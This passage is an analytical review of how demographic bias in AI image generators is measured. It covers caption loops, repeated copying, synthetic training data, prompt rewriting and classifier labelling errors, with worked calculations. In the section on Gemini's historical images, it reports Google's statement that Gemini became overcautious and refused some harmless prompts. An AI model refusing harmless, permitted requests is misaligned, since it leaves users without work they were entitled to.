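Dogan and colleagues connect the rising share of women to the stereotype that women are more emotional, but the share also rose for neutral expressions, which the stereotype doesn't explain. A general default to young women in pictures about feelings would explain more of the results. That default must depend on the subject, however, because Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a model closely related to this generator, generated 70% men when Gupta and Brown asked for people at work.

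The researchers also suspect that LLaVA relied on the wrong parts of the pictures. They mapped which regions affected its choice of a word for the emotion or activity, and found that hair mattered when it shouldn't have. But in PHASE, hair, face, body and background each had 22–28% of the total influence on average, close to the 25% that an even split would give. The maps also cover only the choice of words such as "happy", so they can't show why the generator drew a woman.

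The main results come from large runs of a single round, so they can't show whether the changes accumulate. The researchers stopped after one round because successive captions and pictures were very similar in small tests. But captions that don't mention gender can stay the same while the people in the pictures change, so similar captions aren't evidence that the demographic shift had finished.

The labelling method also differed between the photographs and the new pictures. The photographs kept the labels that came with their collections, which in PHASE record how human annotators perceived each person. LLaVA, which wrote the captions, also labelled the new pictures. Any difference between its judgments and the original labels would therefore look like drift. Having LLaVA label the photographs too would have separated this difference from actual drift.

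The near tripling of women in dance and music is probably too large to be a labelling effect, because recent VLMs rarely mistake the gender of someone clearly visible. The age results are less certain, because LLaVA had to guess an age range from a picture. The near disappearance of Asian people is also less certain, because LLaVA had to choose between "Caucasian", "African-American" and "Asian", with no option for "unsure".

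Even the emotion often got lost. LLaVA recognised happiness in 84% of the happy RAF-DB photographs but in only 53% of the pictures made from its own descriptions of them. The captions were supposed to convey only the emotion, so there is little reason to expect a round to preserve the person's age.

### The "exact replica" chains

Some loops have no captions that the user can see. In 2025, ChatGPT users uploaded a photograph, asked for an "exact replica", and then uploaded each result with the same request for dozens of rounds. In one widely shared chain, a white woman's skin became darker and darker. This is the opposite of the lightening that Seo and colleagues found in single edits.

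The chain proves that the copies weren't exact, but one run with one photograph is poor evidence of a racial tendency.

The model may have been darkening the whole picture rather than changing the woman's race. An editor that darkened the picture by 1% per round would halve its brightness in about 70 rounds, and her face would darken along with the wall behind her. Measuring the skin and the background separately at each step would help test this, as would running the chain many times with portraits of people who have different skin tones.

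*Banana100* (2026) reports a more controlled version, in which researchers asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to replicate pictures 100 times. The model almost always cropped the picture in the first step. Visual noise built up and stayed however the request was worded, and asking the model to remove it didn't preserve the picture either. These copying faults have no obvious connection to race, but they could still change how a person looks.

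Ordinary editing can have the same problem, because users often make one change after another. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) found that, with most editors, the person looked less like the original after each successive edit. An editor that passes a single-edit test may still lose the person's likeness over several edits. The drift was much slower with PHOTA, a system that keeps the person's identity available throughout the edits.

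### Generated images as training data

A slower loop runs through the training data. People post generated images online, and developers collect images from the web and train new models on the mixture. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) simulated one round of this loop. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a new image from each caption in two collections of photographs. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the photographs with these images, kept the captions and trained new models on each version.

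The first collection was CC3M, with almost 2.8 million images from the web. The researchers used it to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and compared groups of people in 12 ways. As the share of generated images rose, the gap between groups widened in one comparison, narrowed in three, stayed about the same in one and showed no clear trend in seven.

On a test of how often the model found the right image for a caption, the gap between age groups widened, while the gap between women and men narrowed. But the age gap narrowed on a measure of how tightly the model groups images of similar people, so whether age bias rose or fell depended on the measure.

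The second collection was COCO, which they used to train two captioners, ClipCap and a standard design they call Transformer. The table shows the LIC scores, which measure how much more the captions reveal about a person than human captions do, and the share of captions with the wrong gender word.

| Share of generated images | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap, LIC for gender | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
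| ClipCap, LIC for skin tone | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| ClipCap, wrong gender | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Transformer, LIC for gender | 3.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Transformer, LIC for skin tone | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Transformer, wrong gender | 11.0% | 12.1% | 14.6% | 10.7% | 11.1% | 13.2% |

ClipCap's skin tone score shows the clearest increase. More than half of that increase came in the last step, which removed the last real photographs and in which overall caption quality also fell sharply. Transformer's gender score doubled with the first 20% of generated images and then fell below its starting point, which looks more like noise than a trend.

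Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why bias didn't rise consistently. The real photographs were already skewed, so replacing them with skewed images may have changed little. In the part of CC3M with demographic labels, 3,166 images showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also tended to blur the faces in groups, which hid people's gender and age. The researchers warn against relying on this blurring to limit bias, because later generators may draw clearer faces.

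COCO's human captions probably helped too, because they often name the person's gender and so left the generator less to fill in than LLaVA's neutral descriptions did. No other generator was trained on the generated images, so the experiment couldn't show what happens after several turns of the loop.

*Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly fine-tuned an image generator on its own pictures, then requested 100 images for each of 10 occupations. The share of women generally rose, even for occupations whose images already showed mostly women. Chance could move the share for a single occupation by about 10 percentage points, but it is less likely to explain a rise across most of them. The shift is in the same direction as the single-round results for emotions, though it would bring the images of a mostly male occupation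 closer to equal shares of men and women.

Quality scores may not reveal such a shift. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which language models were trained repeatedly on text they had generated. Differences between demographic groups grew even as perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, improved.

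## Finding where a skew comes from

Suppose a generator receives 100 requests for "an engineer" and draws 99 men. The cause isn't clear from the pictures alone. The training images may have shown mostly men, or the generator may have exaggerated a milder imbalance in them. The company that runs the generator may also have added words to the prompt without showing the user. The fix depends on the cause, because new training images won't help much if the added words caused the skew.

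The most direct test is to change one suspected cause and measure the skew again. Researchers tested programs that sharpen blurred faces this way, retraining them on racially balanced photographs. Few teams can afford to retrain a large image generator, so most compare its pictures with its training data instead.

### Generated images and training images

Seshadri and colleagues made this comparison for two early versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.4 and 1.5, which learned from LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. They generated 500 images for each of 62 jobs with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of" followed by the job. They also searched LAION for captions that mentioned the job and took a random 500 of the matching images. CLIP then classified the perceived gender of the person in each image. For each job and prompt, they calculated:

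amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so each term is the distance from an even split in either direction.

In the earlier example of engineers, women make up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so the amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The measured amplification was larger, at 18 to 21 points. Women made up 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample and 0–2.6% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on the prompt.

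Across all jobs and prompts, the average amplification for version 1.4 was 12.57 points. This is puzzling because a generator learns by imitating its training images, so it is not obvious why it would exaggerate their skew. Seshadri and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent amplification came from an unfair comparison.

### Captions that mention gender when it is unusual

The prompts never stated a gender, but almost 60% of the training captions did, through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. People also seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions indicated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the training images but only 30% of the male ones.

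Excluding captions that indicate gender changes the reference considerably. Women made up 17.6% of all the mechanics in the training sample. Removing those captions leaves 32% of the women and 70% of the men, so women's share falls to about 9%. The "face" prompt produced 1.6% women, an amplification of 16 points compared with all the mechanics but only about 7 compared with those whose captions don't indicate gender.

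The second comparison is fairer because a generator learns which pictures go with which words. Pictures with the caption "female mechanic" mainly teach it what to draw when someone asks for a female mechanic. A prompt for "a mechanic" is more like the captions that don't mention gender.

In the researchers' version of the engineer example, women make up 40% of the engineers whose captions state a gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. If the two kinds of caption are equally common, women make up 25% of the engineers overall. The generator's 10% is 15 points below that overall share. But it matches the share for captions that, like the prompt, don't state a gender, so the amplification is zero when measured against those captions. The researchers compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up.

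Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. For example, training captions with the word "president" often referred to the head of a company or association, while the generator usually drew a national leader. To reduce such differences, the researchers used a program that measures sentence similarity to select the 500 captions for each job that were most like the prompts. The table shows the average amplification for version 1.4, in percentage points.

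| Training captions used | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the job | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Those that don't indicate gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Similar captions that don't indicate gender | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

Together, the two changes removed about two-thirds of the amplification. The amplification that remained was small enough to be due to chance for the "face" prompt, but not for the "portrait" prompt. The word "portrait" seems to skew the images towards men for many jobs. For example, women made up 82.5% of the surgeons generated with the "face" prompt and 15.6% of those generated with the "portrait" prompt.

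The rest of the amplification could come from further differences in wording, from the generator itself, or from CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses to encode prompts. CLIP was trained on a different set of images that isn't public, so the researchers couldn't measure its contribution.

### Training captions used as prompts

In a final test, Seshadri and colleagues removed the difference in wording by using the training captions as prompts and generating ten images for each. The average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of this drop was almost guaranteed, because when a caption stated a gender, the generator drew that gender 98% of the time. The captions that didn't mention gender are a better test, and for those the amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures were still too large to be due to chance.

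The researchers treat this as a lower bound because real users don't write prompts that exactly match training captions. The generator was also trained on these captions and images, so it may have reproduced their content more closely than it would for similar new captions.

Someone who asks for the face of a mechanic still gets almost no women, but the result suggests a different remedy. If the generator responds to an ordinary prompt by mostly reproducing the images whose captions don't mention gender, developers could change the captions. Deleting "female" from the captions of female mechanics would raise women's share of those images. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts, though they didn't test it.

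### Jobs that changed direction

The averages leave out every job that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the generated ones. Five jobs reversed in this way with all four prompts and both versions of the generator: assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor. Women made up 65% of the supervisors in the training images but only 5–18% of those that version 1.4 generated. The researchers have no explanation for these reversals.

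Many other jobs changed direction with some prompts. With the "face" prompt, 14 of the 62 jobs did, according to the paper's figures, and the average of 10.24 points covers only the other 48.

Including the 14 jobs would have raised that average only slightly, to 10.8, because the formula ignores direction. The share of women among surgeons rose 52 points, from 30% in the training images to 82.5% in the generated ones, but the formula counts this as an amplification of 13. Across the 14 jobs, the share of women changed by about 30 points on average, rising in eight jobs and falling in six. Some of these changes may also come from differences between captions and prompts, but a low average amplification still doesn't mean that the generator stayed close to its training images for every job.

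### Labels for 200 million people

Sampling 500 images per job is enough to study 62 jobs, but not a whole collection. For that, researchers can use the labels that Girrbach and colleagues made for the web collection LAION-400M. A detection program drew a box around each person it found, about 277 million. The team dropped the boxes too small to judge, which left almost 200 million. Classifiers then labeled each person's perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity. To train the classifiers, the team had three VLMs label large samples and mostly kept the images on which all three agreed.

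These labels can reveal a skew before anyone trains a model on the data. When the researchers searched the original web captions for 63 words related to crime, they found that the matching images showed men 57% more often than the full collection did. Black people appeared 51% more often, Middle Eastern people 206% more often (about three times as often), and White people 22% less often. A word search can't distinguish suspects from victims or police officers, but it does show which groups a model would learn to connect with those words.

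For gender, the researchers could also compare the training data with the models, which produced the 60–70% figure given earlier. A straight line fitted to women's share of the training images for each word accounted for 63–64% of the variation between words in two early versions of Stable Diffusion. For a CLIP model trained on the collection, it accounted for 57–71%, depending on which photographs they used to test the model. A curved line added only one to three percentage points.

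A good fit of this kind doesn't rule out amplification. Suppose women's share for four words is 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% in the training images, and 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% in the generated ones. A straight line predicts the generated shares perfectly, so the training data would account for 100% of the variation, even though the generator has doubled every word's distance from an even split.

Girrbach and colleagues caution that the unexplained 30–40% could come from amplification by the model or from more complicated patterns in the data. For example, a word that seldom appears with pictures of women might still become associated with them if it is frequently used beside another word that often appears with them.

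The training shares also include captions such as "female mechanic", which made the first comparison by Seshadri and colleagues misleading. Leaving them out might change how much of the variation the data explains. The versions of Stable Diffusion were also trained on parts of a larger LAION collection, which the researchers only assume is similar. Their results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

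### Instructions that the user never sees

So far, the prompt has been whatever the researchers typed. Many newer generators add to it by passing it through a language model along with a system prompt, a standing instruction written by the developer. The user normally sees neither the system prompt nor the language model's output.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (December 2025) tested whether this step adds bias. It compared six generators on 1,024 prompts about people with various jobs, using ten images per prompt. The bias score runs from 0, when every group appears equally often, to 1, when all the images for a prompt show the same group. The score averages gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, leaving out any attribute the prompt specifies. In the main results, the two generators with an instruction-following language model had the highest scores. The researchers repeated the scoring with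 two other VLMs as judges.

| Generator | Instruction-following language model | Score, InternVL3 as judge | Score, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| FLUX.1-dev | No | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | No | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.867 | 0.897 |

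The differences between neighbouring generators are small, and with GPT-4o as the judge, FLUX.1 Kontext scored higher than SANA. The generators also differ in training data and design, and only two are of the newer kind, so the comparison can't show that the language model caused the higher scores.

The researchers then looked for bias in the text itself. SANA's system prompt is an instruction to write an "Enhanced prompt" with details such as colours, shapes and textures, and it doesn't mention gender. The researchers had SANA's language model, Gemma 2, generate ten responses to each user prompt combined with this instruction. For "A farmer", all ten responses contained male words, and all ten images showed men. The text and images skewed toward the same gender for 64% of the 256 prompts that named only a job.

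That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If 80% of the texts and 80% of the sets of images leaned male and the rest leaned female, the two would agree 68% of the time by chance. SANA's image generator also uses the language model's internal representation of the prompt rather than this written response, so the text is only an indirect sign of what the generator receives.

The link is more direct when a language model rewrites the prompt before the generator receives it. In the same study, a language model expanded short job prompts into detailed scenes. It turned "a credit analyst" into a scene with "a young woman in her late twenties", and "an agricultural scientist" into a scene featuring a middle-aged man with a trimmed beard and glasses. A generator that draws a man from the second scene is following its prompt.

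### Removing the system prompt

Removing the instruction is a better test of its effect than comparing different generators. The researchers first measured whether the language model favoured sentences such as "He is a baker" over ones such as "She is a baker", or the reverse. Without the system prompt, 27% of the jobs that had leaned male and 36% of those that had leaned female became neutral.

The images hardly changed. The table shows the bias scores with the original system prompt, with no system prompt, and with FairPro, the researchers' remedy. FairPro has the language model identify which stereotypes a prompt might trigger, then write a new system prompt for that prompt.

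| | Original system prompt | None | FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA, all attributes | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |
| SANA, gender | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-Image, all attributes | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| Qwen-Image, gender | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.816 |

If the judge labels every image male or female, a gender score of 0.906 means about 95% of the images for a typical prompt show the same gender. Removing SANA's system prompt raised this score slightly. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* calls system prompts a primary driver of bias, but its image results don't support that. The language model may make the same associations without the system prompt, and the part that draws the image may add others.

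FairPro worked better, though SANA's score with it still means about 89% of images show the same gender. Its success shows that hidden text can change who appears in the pictures, but not that the original hidden text caused the skew. Using the same instruction to be fair for every prompt produced slightly more bias than the original system prompt.

### Companies that rewrite prompts

Companies have used hidden steps to reduce skew since at least 2022, when OpenAI added one to its DALL·E 2 generator. It applied whenever a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's tests, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the step in place.

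OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, without correction, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young. OpenAI therefore instructed ChatGPT, which rewrote users' requests before passing them to DALL·E 3, to describe more varied people. For example, ChatGPT turned a request for a portrait of a veterinarian into several detailed scenes with different people in them.

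The rewriting also caused errors. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. Someone who saw only the original prompt and the picture would blame the image generator for these additions. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT and the developer API could give different results because their safeguards differed. So an audit through the API might not describe what ChatGPT users saw.

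Prompt rewriting can also make images less varied. When Brookings asked DALL·E for 20 images of "a successful person", the results reflected a stereotype of young white men in business clothes. Brookings attributed this partly to the detailed prompts the system had written from those three words.

### Gemini's historical images

The best-known failure of a hidden correction led Google to pause Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024. Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke" after the tool misrepresented the race of historical figures.

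The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The feature had launched three weeks earlier and used a generator called Imagen 2. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Together, these faults produced images that Raghavan called "embarrassing and wrong".

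The prompt "football players" doesn't specify ethnicity, so an ethnically varied set of people is a reasonable answer. A particular historical setting can determine what the people should look like even if the prompt doesn't mention race, so the same correction that improved the images of football players made the historical images inaccurate.

Google said it had overcorrected for a lack of variety, but someone who saw only the pictures might have guessed that the training images misrepresented history. Raghavan didn't say what the tuning involved. It could have been further training, a system prompt or rewriting users' prompts, and each would need a different test.

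Two years later, the audit that used prompts such as "a person" tested a newer Gemini model, and software classified 96% of the people in the model's images as white. Outsiders don't know what Google changed in between, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the generator and how much from the tuning.

### What an auditor needs to record

Commercial image generators now routinely make hidden additions to prompts. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, a language model automatically revises each prompt sent through the company's image generation tool. The tool returns the revised prompt with the image, in a field called `revised_prompt`, so an auditor can save it.

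Other services differ in whether developers can turn rewriting off and see the new text. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that rewriting is on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4, but developers can turn it off. The service returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, which covers most audit prompts about jobs but not long descriptions of a scene. Microsoft doesn't allow developers to disable rewriting for DALL·E 3 on its Azure service, but always returns the new text. The same prompt can produce different rewrites, so an auditor has to save the rewritten text for every image.

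A saved prompt lets researchers split one comparison into two. They can compare the user's words with the rewritten words, and then the rewritten words with the picture. In an invented example, an auditor sends "an engineer" 100 times and gets 85 men:

| Rewritten prompt | Number of prompts | Men drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Specifies a man | 70 | 70 |
| Specifies a woman | 10 | 0 |
| Doesn't specify | 20 | 15 |
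| Total | 100 | 85 |

The rewriter specified 70 of the 85 men, but it may have added only about ten to the total. The generator drew men for 75% of the prompts that left gender open, so it would probably have drawn about 75 men without any rewriting. To check this, the auditor would have to send the original prompt with rewriting turned off, which is possible on Google's service but not on Microsoft's.

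Even the revised prompt may not be the whole input. It doesn't include the instructions that told the language model how to revise the prompt. Earlier messages and pictures in a conversation can also affect the result, so an auditor should start a new conversation for each request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can also search the web before producing an image, so identical prompts could lead to different pictures if the search results changed. For outsiders to make a valid comparison, a company would have to disclose its standing instructions and return everything the image generator received, along with the exact version of each model. The auditor would also need to save the date, the settings and any refusals.

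Even with a complete record of the text, researchers could not separate the effect of the training data from that of the generator. They would also need the training images and their captions, because the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion depended heavily on how people had written the captions. Researchers could check those captions because LAION is public. OpenAI describes DALL·E 3's training images as a combination of publicly available and licensed material, which isn't enough to calculate T for even one job.

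## Errors in labelling the people shown

Every large count of the people in images depends on labels from paid workers, a classifier or a VLM, and all of these make more mistakes about some people than about others.

### Gender labels from captions

The easiest way to label gender in photographs is to use captions that people have already written. *Men Also Like Shopping*, the 2017 study of bias amplification, labelled a COCO photograph by whether any of its captions contained the word "man" or "woman", and removed photographs whose captions mentioned both. Dora Zhao and colleagues compared these labels with labels from workers who had looked at the people in the photographs.

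The captions had provided gender labels for 5,413 photographs. The workers' labels matched the caption labels in 66.3% of cases and gave the opposite gender in 1.4%. The other 32.3% had no reliable single gender, for example because the person was too small or the photograph showed both a man and a woman.

The captions rarely gave the wrong gender. Where both methods produced an answer, they conflicted about 2% of the time. The bigger problem is that the captions often gave a gender to people whose gender wasn't clear from the photograph. One caption writer, for example, called a heavily bundled snowboarder a man. A study based on these labels would count "woman" as an error, although nobody can tell the snowboarder's gender from the photograph.

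The workers' labels established the gender in 10,780 usable photographs, but the captions gave the correct gender for only 3,591 of them. The researchers tried adding words such as "boy" and "lady", ignoring small figures and requiring several captions to agree. These changes helped, but every version remained inaccurate or incomplete.

Outright contradictions are too rare to create a large gap in error rates between women and men, and a small gap is harder to trust when a third of the photographs have no clear correct label.

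### People whom human labellers disagree about

Even when workers looked at the photographs, their combined answer was "unsure" for 27% of the people. Contradictory gender labels were most common for children, people with hidden faces and people whose looks went against gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. Studies usually leave out people without an agreed label, so if a captioner tends to call short-haired women "a man", some of those errors would not be counted.

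Workers disagreed more about skin tone. Two workers who labelled the same person differed by an average of almost 0.9 points on a six-point scale. Most of the workers (77%) were white, but workers of different races disagreed no more than workers of the same race. A different mix of workers would therefore probably have produced similar labels.

A difference of one point matters most in the middle of the scale, where the researchers separated lighter skin from darker. It also matters more for the darker group, which is smaller. Workers' labels put 61% of the people in the lighter group and 8% in the darker one. If the workers had mistakenly put 2% of the lighter-skinned people in the darker group, those people would make up about 15% of it.

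### Testing classifiers on requested faces

Researchers can test labels for generated people by asking a generator for a particular group and checking whether a classifier recognises it. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) ran a test of this kind on CLIP and two widely used face analysis tools, FairFace and DeepFace, in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*.

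The researchers had two image generators draw groups of two to four people of the same race and gender, such as three Black women. The prompts covered two genders and four races: white, Black, Asian and Indian. They kept only the pictures in which a program detected the right number of faces, which left 1,832 faces.

| Classifier | Race correct | Gender correct | Race outside the four options |
|---|---|---|---|
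| FairFace | 95.7% | 99.7% | 2.5% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 99.9% | 0% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 92.7% | 7.5% |

These figures may overstate the tools' accuracy. Generators tend to draw stereotypical features when a prompt names a group, as Midjourney did for the PAIRS pictures. A prompt for "a librarian" can produce someone much harder to classify. Removing pictures with the wrong number of detected faces probably also removed many people who were turned away or partly hidden. The researchers also left out Middle Eastern and Latino people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups.

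Some of the errors could also come from the generators, which may not always have drawn the requested group. The three classifiers agreed closely with each other, but they could still share the same mistakes.

### How much error would it take?

Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to label their 8,000 Stable Diffusion images, and found that 76.4% showed men. One of the two researchers checked 50 images by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels. That is a very small check, but whether it is enough depends on how much error the finding could survive. The measured share of men is:

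measured men = true men × (1 − a) + true women × b

Here, a is the share of men the classifier labels as women, and b is the share of women it labels as men. The table shows some possible combinations.

| True share of men | Men labelled as women (a) | Women labelled as men (b) | Measured share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 53% | 76% |
| 50% | 0% | 6% | 53% |
| 81% | 5% | 0% | 77% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 86% |

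If the generators had drawn equal numbers of men and women, and DeepFace had labelled every man correctly, it would have had to mistake 53% of the women for men, which is implausible. Two errors in 50 images are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. Even if the rate were that high and every error were a woman labelled as a man, 62% of the people shown would still be men.

But classifier error alone could produce a gap of 3 points. If half the people shown were women, a classifier that mistook 6% of the women for men, and no men for women, would report 53% men. DeepFace got the gender wrong for 7.3% of the faces in the test described above, so an error of that size would be ordinary.

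This affects one of Gupta and Brown's comparisons. They measured 77% men for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% for SDXL, and report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). But the significance test accounts only for random variation in the images generated. As the third row shows, both versions could have drawn 81% men if DeepFace had mistaken 5% of the men in the older version's images for women. The 50 checked images can't rule this out, since they were spread over 80 combinations of job and version. The 11-point drop from SDXL to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is much harder to attribute to labelling errors.

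Errors can also make a skew look smaller. In the last row, the classifier mislabels men and women at the same rate, so a generator that draws 90% men appears to draw 86%.

### Checking whether errors could imitate the result

A classifier's overall accuracy is little help in judging whether its errors could produce a particular finding. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) show how to check this well in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*. They asked eight generators for portraits of "a person" and of happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted and fearful people, and got 56,000 faces. Asking for negative emotions shifted the portraits towards men, white people and middle-aged people.

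An obvious objection is that a scowl might make a woman look like a man to the classifier, even if the generators drew as many women as before. The researchers used FairFace, and they tested it in three steps:

1. They ran it on real photographs with known labels. It was right about gender 97% of the time, race 90% and age 73%.
2. They ran it on new portraits from the same eight generators, with prompts that named the person's gender, race and age.
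3. They added each emotion to those prompts and tested it again, on 4,000 faces per emotion.

In a test, FairFace correctly labelled the gender of at least 97% of the women for every emotion. It labelled about 58% of the people in the generated images as men when the prompt named no emotion, and 74% when the prompt specified a sad person. Labelling errors alone could explain that rise only if FairFace had mislabelled almost 40% of the women in the sad portraits as men, but its error rate for women in the test was at most 3%.

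The age result is less certain because FairFace mostly confused neighbouring age groups, and the biggest shift in the portraits was also between neighbouring groups. In portraits of angry people, the share aged 20–39 fell from 80% to 40%, while the share aged 40–59 rose from 7.5% to 54%. The researchers report that confusion between young and middle-aged faces stayed low for every emotion, and it would have to be very common to explain a shift this large.

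Wei and colleagues also measured how attractive the faces looked, using a combination of four programs. This combination misjudged 22.7% of women and 9.3% of men in a set of real photographs. That gap could easily create a false difference between the sexes, so the researchers checked the direction of the errors. Among 257 women whom people had rated as medium, the programs rated 56 too high and 35 too low. Among 304 such men, the programs rated 4 too high and 27 too low. Because the programs tended to overrate women, their errors are less likely to explain the finding that disgust, fear and anger lowered women's attractiveness more than men's. The researchers still call that comparison indicative rather than definitive.

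The researchers replaced any picture in which the software couldn't find a face. This was rare overall, but it happened with 29% of one generator's pictures of fearful people and 21% of another's, often because the person had covered their face with both hands. If the generators drew women in that pose more often than men, replacing those pictures would have raised the share of men. Someone could check this by looking through a sample of the discarded pictures.

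### Asking a VLM how stereotyped a picture is

VLMs can label things that a face classifier can't, such as whether a scene fits a stereotype. These labels are harder to validate because there is no correct answer, so they can only be compared with people's opinions.

For IMPLICIT-Bench, Dai and colleagues asked 12 student volunteers to rate 300 images from 0 to 5 for how strongly they showed a given stereotype. The images covered 100 stereotypes, and the students didn't know which kind of prompt had produced each image. The researchers compared the average human rating with the ratings from two VLMs.

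| Stereotypes about | Images | Correlation, people and Qwen3-VL | Correlation, people and Gemma 4 | Average correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, gender, profession and age | 228 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Everything else | 72 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The VLMs followed human opinion well in the first group and much less well in the second, which includes religion, nationality, disability and socioeconomic status. People agreed with each other to nearly the same extent in both groups, so the drop probably isn't just due to harder pictures. The second group also contains 18 images from a separate set of stereotypes about race, for which both correlations were 0.62, so the higher figure doesn't apply to every judgement about race.

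People and VLMs sometimes gave the same picture very different ratings. One prompt asked for the opposite of a gender stereotype, and the resulting picture showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. People gave it an average of 0.4, while both VLMs gave it a 4, apparently because they treated the trophies as masculine. People rated another picture, of someone driving a golf cart at a resort, 4.25 for a racial stereotype, while Qwen3-VL gave it 0.

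The benchmark's main results come from asking the simpler question of which of two attributes an image shows, which reduces labelling errors but doesn't remove them. Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52% of the images from open prompts, while GPT-5.4 found it in 37% of the same images and answered "neither" more often. The two models almost never chose opposite attributes, and both found the stereotype about ten times as often as its opposite. The direction of the skew is therefore well supported, but its measured size depends on which model judges the images. The same was true of the edited portraits, in which VLMs reported much more skin lightening than people did.

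### Judges that share the generator's associations

Labelling errors are especially hard to notice when the judge and the generator have learned the same associations. Suppose both associate hard hats with men. The generator draws an engineer of unclear gender in a hard hat, and the judge labels the person a man because of the hat. The audit then reports a skew that comes partly from the judge. This could easily happen with a VLM that has to choose a gender, since all four VLMs in the experiment with faceless workers labelled every firefighter male. Cropping each picture to the face before labelling it, as Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön did, removes most such clues.

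The labelling model sometimes shares components with the system that made the pictures. Both generators in the classifier test use CLIP to help encode the prompt, so CLIP was labelling pictures that a CLIP model had helped to produce. This may partly explain CLIP's near-perfect gender score, although FairFace did almost as well. The study that compared Stable Diffusion with its training images also used CLIP both in the generator and to label the pictures. In the experiment on loops of captions and pictures, LLaVA labelled people in pictures generated from its own descriptions.

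Dai and colleagues tested how much their results on reducing stereotypes depended on which model judged the images. Qwen3-VL had both rewritten the prompts and scored the images. The images came from Qwen-Image, a generator that encodes prompts with an earlier model from the same family. On a subset of the images, rewriting prompts with knowledge of the stereotype raised the combined score for matching the prompt and avoiding the stereotype by 6.1 points. When InternVL3 rated the stereotypes instead, rewriting lowered the score by 1.9 points, a change that could be due to chance. Two methods that altered the generator's internal representation of the prompt had gained 7.5 and 13.5 points with Qwen3-VL as judge, but these gains also disappeared with InternVL3.

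The evidence is too weak to conclude that Qwen3-VL favoured its own work. InternVL3 also rated the new images as less stereotyped than the originals, but its ratings of the originals were already low, which left little room for improvement. Its ratings also correlated less closely with the students' ratings (0.46, compared with 0.76 for Qwen3-VL), and it was not fully independent of Qwen3-VL because its language component is a Qwen model. Human ratings of the same images would be better evidence.

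### People who don't fit the categories

Some errors come from the limited set of labels a classifier can assign. FairFace labels everyone male or female, so an audit that uses it will never identify anyone as non-binary. A generator that often draws androgynous people could get the same score as one that draws only conventionally masculine men and feminine women. Wei and colleagues argue that a better classifier wouldn't solve this and that researchers need to run audits together with non-binary people.

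Letting labellers answer "unsure" is more honest than forcing them to choose, but it puts different cases under one label, such as a person who looks androgynous and a person who is too far away to see.

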